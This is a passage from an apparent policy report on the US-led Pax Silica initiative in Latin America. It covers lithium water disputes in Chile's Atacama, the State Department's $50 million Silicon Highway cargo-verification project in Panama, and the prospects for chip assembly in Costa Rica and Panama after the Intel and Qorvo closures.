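Copper mining has also taken a lot of water from the basin. The Chilean state sued Albemarle, Escondida and the smaller copper mine Zaldívar over damage to an aquifer at the southern end of the salt flat, and the companies agreed to a settlement worth about $47 million. Escondida had stopped pumping there by 2020 and now uses desalinated seawater. Residents also have reason to distrust SQM, which the environmental regulator charged in 2016 with pumping more brine than its permit allowed.

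NovaAndino's Salar Futuro project would add direct lithium extraction to its evaporation ponds and return used brine to the ground. European ambassadors heard about the project when they visited the company's plant in June, according to the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, 2026). If it works, the company could produce as much lithium while removing much less brine from the basin. But the technology is unproven at this scale in the Atacama, and the project needs a new environmental permit.

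#### Who has to agree

Chile has ratified an international convention that requires governments to consult indigenous peoples about measures that affect them directly. These consultations aim for agreement but do not give communities a veto. In January 2024, Atacameño communities blocked roads to the salt flat because Codelco and SQM had negotiated the basic terms of their partnership without them. The companies then opened talks with the communities' council, and Corfo held a formal consultation before the joint venture could start.

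Corfo and the companies can point to the consultation and to the money the communities receive. Albemarle, for example, pays them 3.5 percent of its Atacama sales. Opponents reply that the consultation came too late to change much, because the deal's main terms were already set, and that the payments have divided the villages. The objection about timing is hard to answer, since the partners signed their agreement in May 2024 and Corfo finished its consultation the following year.

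Pax Silica adds little to this dispute directly, because the Declaration contains no production targets. But demand from Washington gives the government another reason to approve projects quickly. The human rights lawyer José Aylwin raised this wider concern in October, and *La presión de Washington por los minerales críticos y su impacto* (Aylwin, 2026) extended it to the whole southern part of the continent.

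### Should Chile refine more?

Supporters of domestic refining often recall the nitrate boom. In the early twentieth century Chile's economy depended on natural nitrate, used for fertiliser and explosives, until German chemists learned to make a substitute and the industry collapsed. The Centro de Políticas Públicas UC sees a risk that Chile will repeat this with copper and lithium, because it extracts a lot of both but processes too little.

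The economics of copper smelting look bad at first. Smelters currently earn almost nothing from treatment fees, and Chile's are old and expensive to run. They have also polluted nearby towns. Codelco closed its Ventanas smelter after schoolchildren fell ill on several occasions.

China's ban on exports of sulphuric acid strengthens the case for new smelters in Chile. A smelter produces nearly a tonne of acid for each tonne of concentrate it processes, and Chile's leaching mines import a lot of acid. In late 2025 Codelco and the commodity company Glencore agreed to study a smelter in the Antofagasta region that would process 1.5 million tonnes of concentrate a year. It could produce about 1.4 million tonnes of acid and 400,000 tonnes of copper a year, equal to 11 percent of the Chilean copper now refined abroad. The partners have not decided whether to build it and do not expect it to open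 before the early 2030s.

Chile's lithium exports are already mostly refined chemicals, but the country does not make battery materials. The Corfo leases were supposed to help change this by reserving up to 25 percent of the operators' capacity for manufacturers in Chile at a preferential price. In 2018 Corfo chose Molymet, the Chinese company Sichuan Fulin, and a partnership between South Korea's Samsung and POSCO to use lithium from Albemarle, but none of them built a plant. In 2023 it chose the Chinese companies BYD and Tsingshan to use lithium from SQM, but they had dropped their plans by 2025 after lithium prices fell.

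Cheap lithium evidently did not make up for Chile's distance from battery factories and its lack of suppliers for the other materials. The Korean partners withdrew in 2019 because they needed lithium hydroxide for their cathodes and Albemarle's supply did not meet that need.

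## Panama and the cargo-verification project

Some of the copper that Chile sells to the eastern United States travels through the Panama Canal, as does much of the heavy electrical equipment that the region's data centres buy from Asia. Pax Silica's first project in Panama concerns the country's location, not its very large copper mine, Cobre Panamá, which closed in late 2023 after Panama's Supreme Court struck down the owner's contract. Helberg told Bloomberg News that the choice of Panama followed his visit there in May 2026 and reflected the country's own interest, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*.

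The State Department wants to pay for a system that records where AI goods came from and who handled them, so that customs officers can release reliable shipments faster. The news agency AFP called it a kind of digital passport for electronic components, in a report published by Malay Mail (2026). The system could also help enforce US export controls, which restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Smugglers evade these controls by sending chips through third countries, which would be harder with a trustworthy record of each shipment's route.

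### One project with three names

Helberg presented the Pax Silica AI Assistance Project and PaxPass as two separate ventures in June. According to Jewish Insider, the first was a service for partners that ship AI goods through Panama, and the second was an application to speed up the movement of such goods. The State Department's funding notice, *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project*, calls the planned system the Silicon Highway and does not use the name PaxPass.

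The three names very likely belong to one project, since the functions and the sum of $50 million match:

- The Pax Silica AI Assistance Project is the funding programme.
- The Silicon Highway is the shipping corridor that the programme would create, including its software and inspections.
- PaxPass is probably the public name for the application that shippers would use.

The last point is a guess. If PaxPass were a separate product, it would need its own $50 million, and the department is not known to have opened a second competition.

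### What the department is offering

The State Department first posted the notice, numbered DFOP0019193, on 1 July 2026, about three months after it announced the Pax Fund. The official listing now shows 14 August, the posting date of the second version. The department did not publicise the competition until 12 August, which was the last day for questions and eight days before the deadline. One applicant asked for an extension to 8 September because of the project's scale and complexity, but the department refused.

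| Term | Details |
|---|---|
| Total funding | About $50 million, if the money is available |
| Awards | One to three, each worth between $1 million and $50 million |
| Eligible applicants | US companies, non-profit organisations and universities |
| Deadline | 20 August 2026 |
| Planned start | 30 September 2026 |
| Duration | 24 months, or up to 36 with a very strong justification |
| Phase 1 | Panama |
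| Phase 2 | Other countries, which the department expects to choose after about 12 months |

The $50 million is both the maximum for one award and the budget for the whole project. The State Department's *Questions and Answers* (2026) confirms that three winners would have to share it and that it must also cover the second phase. At least part of the money comes from the International Technology Security and Innovation Fund, which Congress created in the CHIPS Act of 2022.

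The official listing gives the expected funding as $0. Bureaucracy Times' *Inside the Proposed $50 Million Silicon Highway* (2026) describes this as curious and in need of explanation. The first version of the listing had no figure in that field, so the zero probably means that nobody entered an amount.

Each award is a cooperative agreement, a type of grant in which the funding agency stays closely involved in the work. The State Department will approve each stage before the next begins, as well as all foreign participants and sub-awardees. When an applicant asked why the department had not chosen an ordinary contract, officials replied that the system was meant to benefit all participating countries, not only the United States.

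The winners can recover their costs and charge users fees, but they cannot make a profit from running the project. After the pilot, someone other than the US government has to pay for the system, which could be Panama's government or the shippers. Charging shippers seems fairer because they would gain most from faster release, but they will pay only if the time saved is worth more than the fee.

Panamanian companies cannot apply on their own, but an American applicant can include them as partners. The State Department says it does not require Spanish and will only assess whether applicants have experience in the countries or region concerned. Not requiring Spanish is a strange choice, because Panamanian customs officers will have to learn to operate the system independently.

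Of the other four Latin American countries that joined in June, only Costa Rica is on the notice's list of 21 eligible economies. The list omits Argentina, Chile and El Salvador but includes Indonesia, Taiwan, Turkey and Vietnam, which have not signed the Declaration. The State Department told applicants that activities are limited to the listed economies, so a Chilean port could not join the second phase under the current rules. The omissions may be accidental. The notice also gives an outdated count of sixteen partners, which suggests that officials wrote parts of it before the June summit.

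No winner is publicly known. Bureaucracy Times could not verify one by 17 November, seven weeks after the planned start. The department had promised to inform unsuccessful applicants by 30 November, so the companies involved may know more than the public. Federal spending records often appear weeks after an agency signs an award, and a recent one could still appear there.

### The journey of one container

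The cargo-verification system does not exist yet, so the steps below apply the State Department's plan to an invented shipment. A manufacturer in Taiwan sends 40 AI servers to a data centre in Costa Rica, and the container changes ships in Panama.

1. The manufacturer's shipping agent submits the manifest and the security data that customs authorities require before arrival. It can add optional documents such as the commercial invoice. The software compares them. If the invoice lists 40 servers but the manifest gives a weight of two tonnes, something is wrong, because 40 servers of this type weigh about five.
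2. At the freight facility, a worker seals the container and signs a digital record with the time, place and seal number. The trucking company, the port and the shipping line add their own signed entries when they take over the container.
3. An inspector scans the container with X-rays and may photograph the goods. AI models compare the images with the declaration and look for the wrong kind of product, an unexpected density or a missing item.
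4. The system combines the documents, custody records and images into a risk assessment. The department has not specified a scale or the score at which it would flag a container.
5. Panama's customs authority sees the result and decides whether to release the container, ask for more documents or open it.
6. If everything matches, the shipper becomes eligible for a registry of trusted companies, whose goods can use a "Fast Lane" at customs. If Costa Rica joins the second phase, its officers could release the servers quickly on arrival without repeating all the checks.

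The signed records use a standard cryptographic method. Each company has a secret digital key, which it uses to produce a code for every entry it makes. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code. If someone later changes the seal number, the code no longer matches the entry, and anyone who checks it can detect the change.

This protects the record against tampering, but it doesn't ensure that the original entry was accurate. If a dishonest worker puts the wrong servers in the container before sealing it, every later company will find the seal intact and sign for the container. The scan is supposed to catch this. It should work well when someone has declared servers as furniture, but less well when a case contains a restricted processor in place of a similar one that is legal to export, because an X-ray shows shape and density, and two generations of processor can look much alike.

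In the more detailed description, the custody record would also end at the destination port, although the department's broader aims include tracking goods as far as "end-use deployment". This is an important gap for export controls because a front company can legally receive servers in one country and then resell them to a buyer in China.

The department wants to include minerals, but they are harder to track than servers. A server has a serial number, but a copper smelter melts concentrate from several mines together, so nobody can tell afterwards which mine a plate of copper came from. The system would have to use bookkeeping instead. For example, if 30 percent of a smelter's concentrate came from approved mines, the smelter could sell 30 percent of its copper as approved.

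Together, these checks could still make inspections much more efficient. A shipper may have to give similar information to a port, a shipping line and two customs authorities, each with its own software. The State Department wants one platform to connect these existing systems, and it has let applicants choose the technical standard for links with the canal authority and customs. Connecting so many systems may be the hardest part of the project, and 24 months is a short time to do it.

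### Who controls the system and its data

Panama's customs authority would keep the power to release or detain goods, and the system would advise its officers. But officers with hundreds of containers to clear may accept most of the system's ratings without looking further, because an officer who releases a flagged container will get the blame if it turns out to contain contraband.

A panel of US government experts scores the applications, but its ratings are advisory, and Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs, makes the final decision. His office will work with the winner to identify possible countries for the second phase, and the department will choose among them. The notice does not describe a Panamanian role in choosing the winner.

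It is unclear who would hold the cargo data. The State Department reserves its right to use the intellectual property created under the project. Under the federal grant rules it cites, the winner would normally own the software, while the US government could use it for federal purposes and obtain data produced under the award. The published documents do not settle whether a company's invoices and shipping records count as such data. They also do not specify where the servers would be, how long the records would be kept or which foreign agencies could search them.

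Shippers' records reveal what they sell, to whom and at what price. One applicant pointed out that the winner might itself run a freight business, or own companies whose goods the system would assess. It could then see who its rivals' customers are, or benefit when rivals' shipments are delayed. The State Department replied that applicants must disclose such conflicts and that it would put any necessary safeguards in the award terms. Publishing those terms would be worthwhile because the quality of the safeguards depends on them.

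The department describes the project as an alternative to an insecure "national transportation and logistics platform" that a strategic competitor could use for economic coercion. It does not name the competitor, but the wording closely resembles the official name of LOGINK, a logistics data platform run under China's transport ministry. American officials worry that LOGINK lets Beijing monitor other countries' trade. A platform that the United States pays for and supervises would collect the same kind of information, so Panama could reasonably ask for written limits on American access.

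### How many alarms would be false?

Even an accurate system would mostly flag innocent shippers, because very few containers are likely to be misdeclared. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 containers are misdeclared, and that the system catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It would flag 9 misdeclared containers and about 100 correctly declared ones. These figures are hypothetical because the department has not published an accuracy target.

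| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdeclared | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Correctly declared | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109 | 9,891 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of the 109 flagged containers are actually misdeclared:

9 ÷ 109 = 8 percent, or about one in twelve

The system is still useful. Officers who opened 109 containers at random would find 0.1 misdeclared ones on average, so it makes their inspections about 80 times more productive. But a flag should lead to an inspection, not to a fine or a refusal, because the shipper is probably innocent. A company that sends 200 correctly declared containers a year can expect about two wrong flags.

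Reducing false alarms would help more than catching the last misdeclared container. If the system wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of correctly declared containers, it would raise about 10 false alarms, and almost half of all flags would be right. If it caught all 10 misdeclared containers but still wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest, about nine in ten flags would be wrong.

A container that the system wrongly fails to flag could go through the Fast Lane and get less attention than it would today. Smugglers would also have a strong motive to buy or imitate a company on the trusted registry. Customs officers could guard against this by opening a few Fast Lane containers at random, which would also show how often the system is wrong.

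#### What a wrongly flagged shipper can do

The notice gives shippers no way to see, correct or appeal a rating. Bureaucracy Times also found no complete public framework for human review or appeals. A shipper whose goods are held up in Panama could give customs more documents, ask for a physical inspection and use whatever remedies Panamanian law offers against the customs decision.

These remedies may not apply to the risk rating. An officer could release the container after a day while the system still rates the company as risky. The shipper could then face a delay each time, or never get onto the trusted registry, and would have no formal decision to challenge. Small exporters would suffer most, because they send too few containers to build a long record and often have no compliance staff.

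The department could fix much of this in the award terms by requiring the operator to give the shipper a reason for each flag, have a person review disputed cases within a day or two, and correct the company's record after a clean inspection. These steps would cost little compared with scanners and software.

### BigBear.ai's commercial system

A private system with some of the same functions was under development in Panama before the competition. BigBear.ai, an American company that sells AI software to defence and border agencies, announced a partnership with Panama's Narval Group in August 2025. They work through a company called International Shipping Compliance. In May 2026 BigBear.ai said that Panama Transshipment Group had agreed to deploy the technology, according to Bureaucracy Times.

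The system is for the "Dry Canal", the transport and logistics network that links Panama's two coasts over land. BigBear.ai advertises biometric identity checks, vehicle monitoring, container-seal checks and AI anomaly detection. The system partly overlaps with the Silicon Highway, which would add customs data, X-ray analysis and a record that continues into other countries.

One applicant told the State Department that ISC was already "running live" and asked whether the project would build on existing systems or start afresh. Officials did not express a preference for ISC and repeated that the platform should connect with the many products that shippers, ports and customs already use. They did not confirm the applicant's claim, so the exchange is weak evidence of how far ISC has progressed.

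There is no evidence that the department favoured BigBear.ai or that the company applied for the money. Bureaucracy Times checked the company's securities filing and a lobbying disclosure. The disclosure did not mention Pax Silica or the State Department. BigBear.ai has relevant experience, including work for US Customs and Border Protection through contracting partners. It also bought some assets of CargoSeer, an Israeli customs technology company, for about $5 million. Any applicant could earn points for existing work in Panama, since the scoring rewards experience in the region. The State Department denied giving any company private guidance.

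If another company wins, Panama could have two overlapping systems. Unless the systems exchange data, a trucking company on the Dry Canal might have to register the same container twice.

### How much AI cargo uses the canal

About 3 percent of the world's maritime trade goes through the Panama Canal, according to PYMNTS. The canal is much more important to the United States than to most countries. Around 72 percent of the ships that use it are going to or from American ports, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency.

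Most AI processors and many complete servers travel by air, though, and trucks bring those assembled in Mexico across the border. An exact share is hard to establish because trade statistics do not separate AI servers from other computers. The reason for flying them is easier to show. Take a rack of AI servers that weighs 1,400 kilograms and costs $3 million. At an assumed air freight rate of $8 per kilogram, flying it from Taiwan to the United States costs:

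1,400 × $8 = $11,200, or 0.4 percent of its value

A ship might take 30 days longer. If the owner pays 10 percent annual interest on the money tied up in the rack, the delay alone costs:

$3,000,000 × 10 percent × 30 ÷ 365 = about $24,700

So flying the rack would be cheaper even if sea freight were free. The owner also loses a month of computing if the rack goes by sea, and the hardware ages quickly. Saving a day at Panamanian customs would be far too little to make the ship the better choice.

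The canal matters more for the heavier and cheaper parts of a data centre. Large transformers from South Korea, cooling equipment, generators and batteries normally go by sea, and those bound for the eastern or southern United States often use the canal. Chilean copper shipped to American ports on the Gulf of Mexico or the Atlantic often does too. But faster customs would do very little to shorten the wait for a large transformer, which is often two years or more, mainly because the factories are full.

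Panama may still be a good place for a pilot, because its ports handle more than nine million standard container units a year, most of them bound for other countries. This traffic would give the system data on many different shippers, routes and products. The plans also include advance screening data for air cargo, so the project could cover goods that pass through Panama City's airport. Covering the airport might be more useful for AI servers than anything at the canal.

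### Why faster customs does not shorten the queue

A container that stays on its ship during the canal passage does not need to clear Panamanian customs, so the Fast Lane could save it time only at its destination. In Panama, the system would mainly help containers that leave their ship for another ship, a truck, a train or a warehouse in the country.

To pass through the canal, a ship needs a slot, which the shipping line can book in advance or buy at auction. A ship without one waits in the queue. The Panama Canal Authority assigns slots to whole ships, and customs has no part in the decision. If a ship carries 10,000 containers and 50 of them have passed every check, those 50 will wait as long as the others.

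Fiscal 2025 was the canal's last full year before Panama joined Pax Silica. Ships made 13,404 transits that year, about 37 a day and 19.3 percent more than the year before, according to Chambers' *Shipping 2026* (2026), a legal guide to the industry. The larger locks, which opened in 2016, handled 3,342 of those transits.

The supply of fresh water limits how many ships can pass through the canal. Its locks draw on an artificial lake that also supplies drinking water to much of the population. An average passage sends roughly 200 million litres into the sea. During the drought of 2023 and 2024, the canal authority cut daily transits from about 36 to as few as 22. More than 160 ships were waiting at one point in August 2023, and in November a Japanese company paid almost $4 million at auction to jump the queue. Container lines coped better than most because they sail on fixed schedules and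 book early.

The Iran war probably pushed auction prices up again in 2026. When the Strait of Hormuz closed, Asian buyers had to replace fuel from the Gulf, and American gas and oil products often reach Asia through the canal. A fuel tanker that urgently needs a slot competes with container ships for the same locks, whatever the customs status of their containers.

The canal authority plans to spend more than $8 billion over ten years on water supply, gas pipelines, roads between the two coasts and container terminals, according to Chambers. The main water project is a dam on the Indio River, which the authority does not expect to finish until the early 2030s. Any of these investments would increase the canal's capacity more than a cargo-verification system could.

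A 1977 treaty with the United States requires the canal to be open to peaceful ships of all nations on equal terms, so Panama could not easily solve the problem by giving priority to ships with Pax Silica cargo. Faster passage for members' goods would invite complaints from China and other countries outside the group. The Fast Lane avoids this because it applies to customs, not to the locks.

For containers that change ships in Panama, the benefit of the Fast Lane will depend on the timetable. Many connecting services leave once a week. If a customs check makes the container in the earlier example miss its ship to Costa Rica, the servers arrive a week late, and the Fast Lane could prevent that. If the ship is not due to leave for another three days, the container clears customs sooner but still waits on the quay until the ship leaves.

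## Chip assembly, testing and technology services in Costa Rica and Panama

Intel and Qorvo, the only companies that assembled and tested chips in Costa Rica, decided in 2025 to move that work to Asia. Panama has never had a chip industry. Both governments now hope to attract new investment in assembly, testing and packaging, the last stage of chip production.

### How a plant assembles and tests a chip

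A chip factory delivers its silicon as thin discs called wafers, each of which can carry hundreds of chips. Most chips then go through six steps:

1. A machine touches each chip on the wafer with tiny needles and records which ones work.
2. Another machine grinds the wafer thinner and cuts it into separate chips.
3. The plant places each working chip on a small circuit board, called a substrate, and joins the two with solder. Many cheaper chips have very thin metal wires instead.
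4. It seals the chip in plastic or fixes a metal lid on top to carry away heat.
5. It runs some types of chip at high temperature and voltage, so that weak ones fail before they reach a customer.
6. A tester sends signals through the chip and checks the results. The plant then sorts the chips by speed and power use, and the best ones sell for more.

Assembly and testing suit a small country because they cost much less than making the chips themselves. A factory for advanced chips costs $20 billion or more, about a fifth of Costa Rica's annual economic output. Intel committed $600 million in 2021 to restart its Costa Rican assembly and testing line, according to *Examining the domestic semiconductor ecosystem*, part of an OECD review of Costa Rica. An assembly plant also needs less water and fewer highly specialised engineers than a chip factory.

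But companies can also leave a plant at low cost if it was cheap to open. In 2025, Costa Rica exported more chip-making equipment than usual because companies were shipping their machines out of the country.

### Why AI accelerators are harder to package

An ordinary package usually holds one chip. An AI accelerator combines one or more large processors with several stacks of memory chips. In the most common design, the processors and memory sit side by side on a thin layer with extremely fine wiring, so data can move between them quickly. The connections are much smaller and closer together than in an ordinary package, so the plant needs cleaner rooms and more precise machines.

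Mistakes are also more expensive. Suppose a package has ten parts and the plant attaches each one correctly 99 percent of the time:

0.99¹⁰ = 90 percent

One package in ten fails, and the failure can ruin nine good parts along with the bad one. Companies therefore prefer to do the packaging close to the chip factory, where engineers can quickly trace a fault. TSMC does most of its packaging in Taiwan.

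Neither Costa Rica nor Panama is known to have packaged accelerators of this kind. Ordinary packaging still matters for AI because a server also needs central processors, network chips and dozens of small power chips. Costa Rica has experience with some of these. The lines Intel is moving to Vietnam are for data-centre chips, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Intel relocates key assembly and testing lines to Ho Chi Minh City* (2026).

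### Intel's second departure

Intel has closed its Costa Rican assembly operation twice. It opened the first plant in 1998 and moved the work to Asia in 2014, cutting 1,500 jobs. It restarted assembly and testing in 2020, when the pandemic had disrupted supplies and American companies wanted production closer to home.

In July 2025 Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced that the company would move its Costa Rican assembly and testing work to its larger sites in Vietnam and Malaysia. In *Steps in the Right Direction*, Tan blamed earlier managers for investing "too much, too soon" and leaving Intel with too many underused factories. *Más de 6.000 empleos se han perdido por cierres y reorganizaciones empresariales* (Ramírez, 2026) reported that the Costa Rican plant had closed by October 2026.

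Intel still employs engineers and office staff in Costa Rica. It had 3,400 employees there before the decision and expected to keep more than 2,000, according to bne IntelliNews' *Intel pulls back from Costa Rica in fresh blow to manufacturing hub*. Ramírez put the job losses at 1,500 or more, which would leave about 1,900 at most. Both figures could be right if some of those who lost their jobs were contractors.

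The remaining work is valuable but much smaller in scale. Intel expanded its research and business services in Costa Rica after the first plant closure, but the subsidiary's sales still fell from $1.1 billion in 2013 to $204 million in 2016, according to the OECD.

The second closure will be hard to see in goods trade figures because Intel owned the chips throughout the process, so Costa Rica recorded most of the plant's exports as a processing service. These service exports rose from about $114 million a year before Intel's return to $750 million afterwards, according to *Intel to close Costa Rica assembly plant* (Naranjo, 2025). If they fall back to the old level, Costa Rica will lose around $640 million a year, or roughly 2 percent of its exports of goods and services.

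Qorvo, which makes radio chips, closed its Costa Rican operation in July 2025 after 29 years. It moved the work to Vietnam, Malaysia and the Philippines, and 300 people lost their jobs. Of these three countries, only the Philippines is known to have signed the Pax Silica Declaration.

### Costa Rica's offer after Intel

Costa Rica's chip industry had just become much smaller when the country joined Pax Silica, but none of the three ministers whose statements Murillo collected mentioned this.

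Costa Rica's chip industry was small even before the closures. About 5,000 people worked for chip-related companies in 2022, according to the OECD. The medical device industry had 41,000 workers. Costa Rica's largest chip exports in 2025, not counting processing services, were processors and controllers ($37 million), other integrated circuits ($34 million) and amplifiers ($21 million). The country imported more chips than it exported.

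Some companies have invested since Intel's announcement or shortly before it:

- Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-factory equipment, set up a service centre in 2025.
- Zollner, a German company that builds electronics for other manufacturers, expanded its plant in August 2026 and plans to add 500 jobs, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *Zollner amplió su planta de producción en Costa Rica* (2026).

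Teradyne and Advantest, which make chip-testing machines, also operate in Costa Rica. These companies keep the country connected to the chip industry, but none is known to be replacing the lost assembly lines.

Costa Rica's government is still looking for a company to build a new chip assembly plant. Its trade and investment agency, PROCOMER, opened an office in Silicon Valley in February to find technology and chip investors (PROCOMER, 2026). In October, the agency promoted the country at SEMICON West, a large chip-industry fair in San Francisco (PROCOMER, 2026). No new assembly plant had been publicly announced by early December.

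#### Free-zone terms

Costa Rica's main financial incentive is the free-zone regime, which PROCOMER manages. Qualifying companies pay no duty on imported equipment and materials. Service exporters in the San José metropolitan area generally pay no income tax for eight years, then half the normal 30 percent rate for four. Outside the area, these periods are 12 and six years. Manufacturers' terms depend on the location and size of the investment.

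For a service company in San José with a profit of $10 million a year, the difference over 12 years is large:

| | Ordinary rules | Free zone |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 8 | $24 million | $0 |
| Years 9 to 12 | $12 million | $6 million |
| Total income tax | $36 million | $6 million |

However, Costa Rica's neighbours offer similar or better terms. The Dominican Republic, which also wants chip assembly plants, exempts companies from corporate tax for 15 years, according to Kotasthane's *Review of the Dominican Republic’s Enabling Environment*. Tax breaks also did not stop Intel and Qorvo from leaving Costa Rica. The country's free zones as a whole lost 2,205 jobs in 12 months, according to *Zonas francas*, a La Nación editorial that urged the government to act.

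### Engineering, software and cybersecurity

Business and computer services earn Costa Rica several billion dollars a year, far more than chips do. The country has an educated workforce that can work with colleagues in the United States during normal business hours.

Intel's remaining engineers do work that doesn't require an assembly plant in the country, mainly design and validation. Before production, they simulate a chip's design in software to check that it works as intended. When the first samples arrive, they run them in real machines to find faults the simulations missed. Other engineers write the programs for the test machines that check every finished chip.

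Costa Rica could also offer cybersecurity services, since chip companies have to protect their designs and a computer virus can stop a factory. The OECD's *Assessment and recommendations* for Costa Rica suggests connecting local cybersecurity companies with chip manufacturers. The country gained experience of the problem in 2022, when a ransomware attack disabled its tax and customs systems and the president declared a national emergency. The United States later provided $25 million to improve the government's defences. Costa Rica's restrictions on Chinese telecoms suppliers may also reassure some American customers.

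Service jobs can move too, usually faster than factories. Amazon cut about 1,000 jobs in Costa Rica in 2026 and Microsoft at least 400, according to Ramírez. Western Union plans to cut more than 1,000 and move positions to Guatemala, Lithuania and the Philippines. AI can now do much routine programming and customer support, so engineering work that requires access to physical chips may be a safer specialisation.

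### Panama's plans for a chip industry

Panama's government named semiconductors as one of the sectors it hoped to strengthen by joining Pax Silica, according to Crítica's *Panamá se incorpora a Pax Silica para potenciar el desarrollo tecnológico* (2026). But manufacturing makes up only about 5 percent of the economy, and investment in chips has "yet to materialise", according to the OECD's *Assessment and recommendations* for Panama.

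The OECD regards assembly, testing and packaging as a logical way into the industry. Its review, published in 2026, covers four areas:

| Area | Strengths | Gaps | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment rules | Special economic zones with tax, labour and migration benefits | Overlapping schemes that investors find hard to compare | Choose one part of the industry first and put all procedures on one website |
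| Skills | New training centre and foreign university partners | Few engineering students, weak English and limits on hiring foreigners | Technical courses, exchanges and foreign lecturers |
| Local companies | Experience in logistics | Little early-stage finance and almost no private research spending | A public-private investment fund and support for start-ups |
| Energy and water | Low power costs for companies and plenty of fresh water | Unreliable supply and heavy dependence on hydropower | More solar and wind power, and water recycling |

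The OECD concludes that Panama is "well positioned" to enter the chip industry if it adopts the right policies. This seems generous, since the same review finds serious gaps in skills, finance and electricity. McGee, Romaniega Sancho and colleagues, who wrote the review, acknowledge that the US State Department helped pay for it. The department also runs Pax Silica and has an interest in an encouraging result. The review's frank description of the gaps is more useful than its overall verdict.

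#### The strategy and the universities

Panama's then president, Laurentino Cortizo, launched a chip strategy on 30 April 2024, according to the International Trade Administration's *Panama*. The OECD still described the national strategy as forthcoming in 2026, probably because Cortizo issued a decree with general guidelines and left the detailed plan for later. The decree created a commission to coordinate the work and announced a national fund for the industry. The OECD criticised the education ministry's absence from the commission, although the ministry is expected to join one of the commission's sub-committees.

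Panama has made more progress on training. It has agreements with two American universities, Arizona State and Purdue, and offers scholarships for master's and doctoral degrees in chip technology. Arizona State is helping the Technological University of Panama design a chip programme in English and set up a research and training centre called C-TASC. The centre was not yet fully operational at the time of the OECD review.

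A more recent agreement with Purdue's Krach Institute gives government officials, rather than engineers, access to online courses in "tech diplomacy", which cover the role of technology in national power and economic competition. The Krach Institute (2026) announced the agreement at an event in Washington in April and promised "high-impact deals" between government and industry, but did not name any.

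Training engineers before there are employers is risky. The OECD calls this a "chicken and egg" problem because chip companies want trained workers before they invest, while students want to see jobs before they choose the subject. In 2023, only 1,671 people were studying electrical engineering at Panamanian universities. If no plant opens, the best graduates may leave for countries that have one. Panama could reduce the risk by teaching skills that medical device or car parts companies also need.

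The chip industry has also urged Panama to join an expanded World Trade Organization agreement that abolishes tariffs on more technology products. Costa Rica already belongs. The International Trade Administration warned that American companies may be unlikely to invest in Panama unless it joins. Panama's special zones offer relief from import duties anyway, so joining might matter more as a signal to investors than for the money it would save them.

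As of December 2026, no company is publicly known to have committed to a chip plant in Panama. The OECD suggests that the country could begin by storing and delivering supplies for chip companies elsewhere in the region. This would make good use of its ports and airport, but Panama has fewer potential customers now that Intel and Qorvo have closed their Costa Rican plants.

### US support since 2023

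The United States began supporting both countries' chip plans three years before they joined Pax Silica. In July 2023 the State Department announced partnerships with Costa Rica and Panama under the CHIPS Act's International Technology Security and Innovation Fund. The fund was to receive $500 million over five years, according to the technology news site Verdict, and one of its aims was to expand assembly, testing and packaging in allied countries.

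Both partnerships began with a study of the country's existing industry, rules, workforce and infrastructure. The International Trade Administration expected the OECD to publish the Panamanian study in autumn 2024, but it appeared in 2026. By then Intel had stopped assembling chips in Costa Rica. The OECD updated its review of Costa Rica and maintained that the recommendations were still relevant. That claim is reasonable for advice on English teaching or roads, but less so for forecasts of how many workers the industry will need.

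The fund also supported Mexico and Vietnam, which compete with Costa Rica and Panama for the same plants. Washington wants several alternatives to China and Taiwan, so its support for Costa Rica does not mean that it favors the country over its rivals. Intel, an American company in which the US government has owned a stake since August 2025, has continued to move its Costa Rican work to Vietnam.

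Pax Silica partly continues the earlier programme, since some of the money for the cargo project in Panama comes from the same fund. Membership adds regular contact with Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and other countries whose companies make chips or chip equipment. The Foundry School could help train technicians, and a packaging plant would probably fit the Pax Fund's aims. But the Philippines and India can get the same help, and they have much larger workforces and already package chips.

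### Is it worth producing closer to the United States?

Lower freight costs are a weak argument for packaging chips in Central America. A packaged server processor weighs perhaps 100 grams. At the air freight rate of $8 per kilogram used earlier for AI servers, shipping one from Vietnam costs about 80 cents, while the processor may sell for several thousand dollars.

Plant size matters more than shipping costs. Suppose a company has two plants, each with fixed costs of $60 million a year and room for 20 million chips, but each handles only 10 million. The fixed cost is $6 per chip. If the company closes one plant and moves all the work to the other, that cost falls to $3. Even free shipping from the closer plant would not make up the $3 difference.

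Tan gave roughly this reasoning for closing the Costa Rican plant. Intel's Vietnamese site is its largest for assembly and testing, and exported $11.67 billion of products in 2025, according to ITPC's *Intel relocates key assembly and testing lines to Ho Chi Minh City*. Malaysia has about 13 percent of the world's assembly and testing business and many local suppliers. Mexico already assembles AI servers and is trying to attract chip packaging, according to Kotasthane's *Promoting the Development of the Semiconductor Ecosystem in Mexico* (2026).

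Labour has also become more expensive in Costa Rica for companies that earn dollars. A monthly salary of 1 million colones cost about $1,450 in mid-2022, when a dollar bought around 690 colones. In 2025, the same salary cost $2,000 at a typical rate of 500 colones to the dollar. Ramírez lists the exchange rate among the reasons companies have cut jobs, along with payroll costs and shortages of some technical skills.

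The shortage of engineers is harder to judge since the closures. A government survey had found that the chip industry would need at least 25 percent more workers by 2026. For a workforce of 5,000, that is 1,250 people, fewer than Intel and Qorvo have let go. A new plant could therefore hire experienced technicians quickly, but only if it opened before they settled into other jobs. In the longer run, the OECD is more concerned about weak English, students who drop out of technical degrees and universities that update their courses too slowly. *Iniciativa busca capacitar personal en industria de semiconductores y alta tecnología* (Murillo, 2026) describes a new programme, Skill Forward, that tries to connect companies' needs with faster training.

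Costa Rica's electricity is almost entirely renewable, which appeals to companies with climate targets. But about two thirds of it comes from hydropower, which produces less in dry years, and the OECD advises the country to keep prices competitive. A proposed AI data centre in Limón could add up to 200 megawatts of demand, according to La República's *Limón albergaría primer data center para inteligencia artificial del país* (2026). Running at that level all year, it would use about 1.75 terawatt-hours, roughly 15 percent of the country's current consumption. Water is a smaller obstacle for packaging than for making silicon, but the OECD wants Costa Rica and Panama to encourage companies to recycle more of it.

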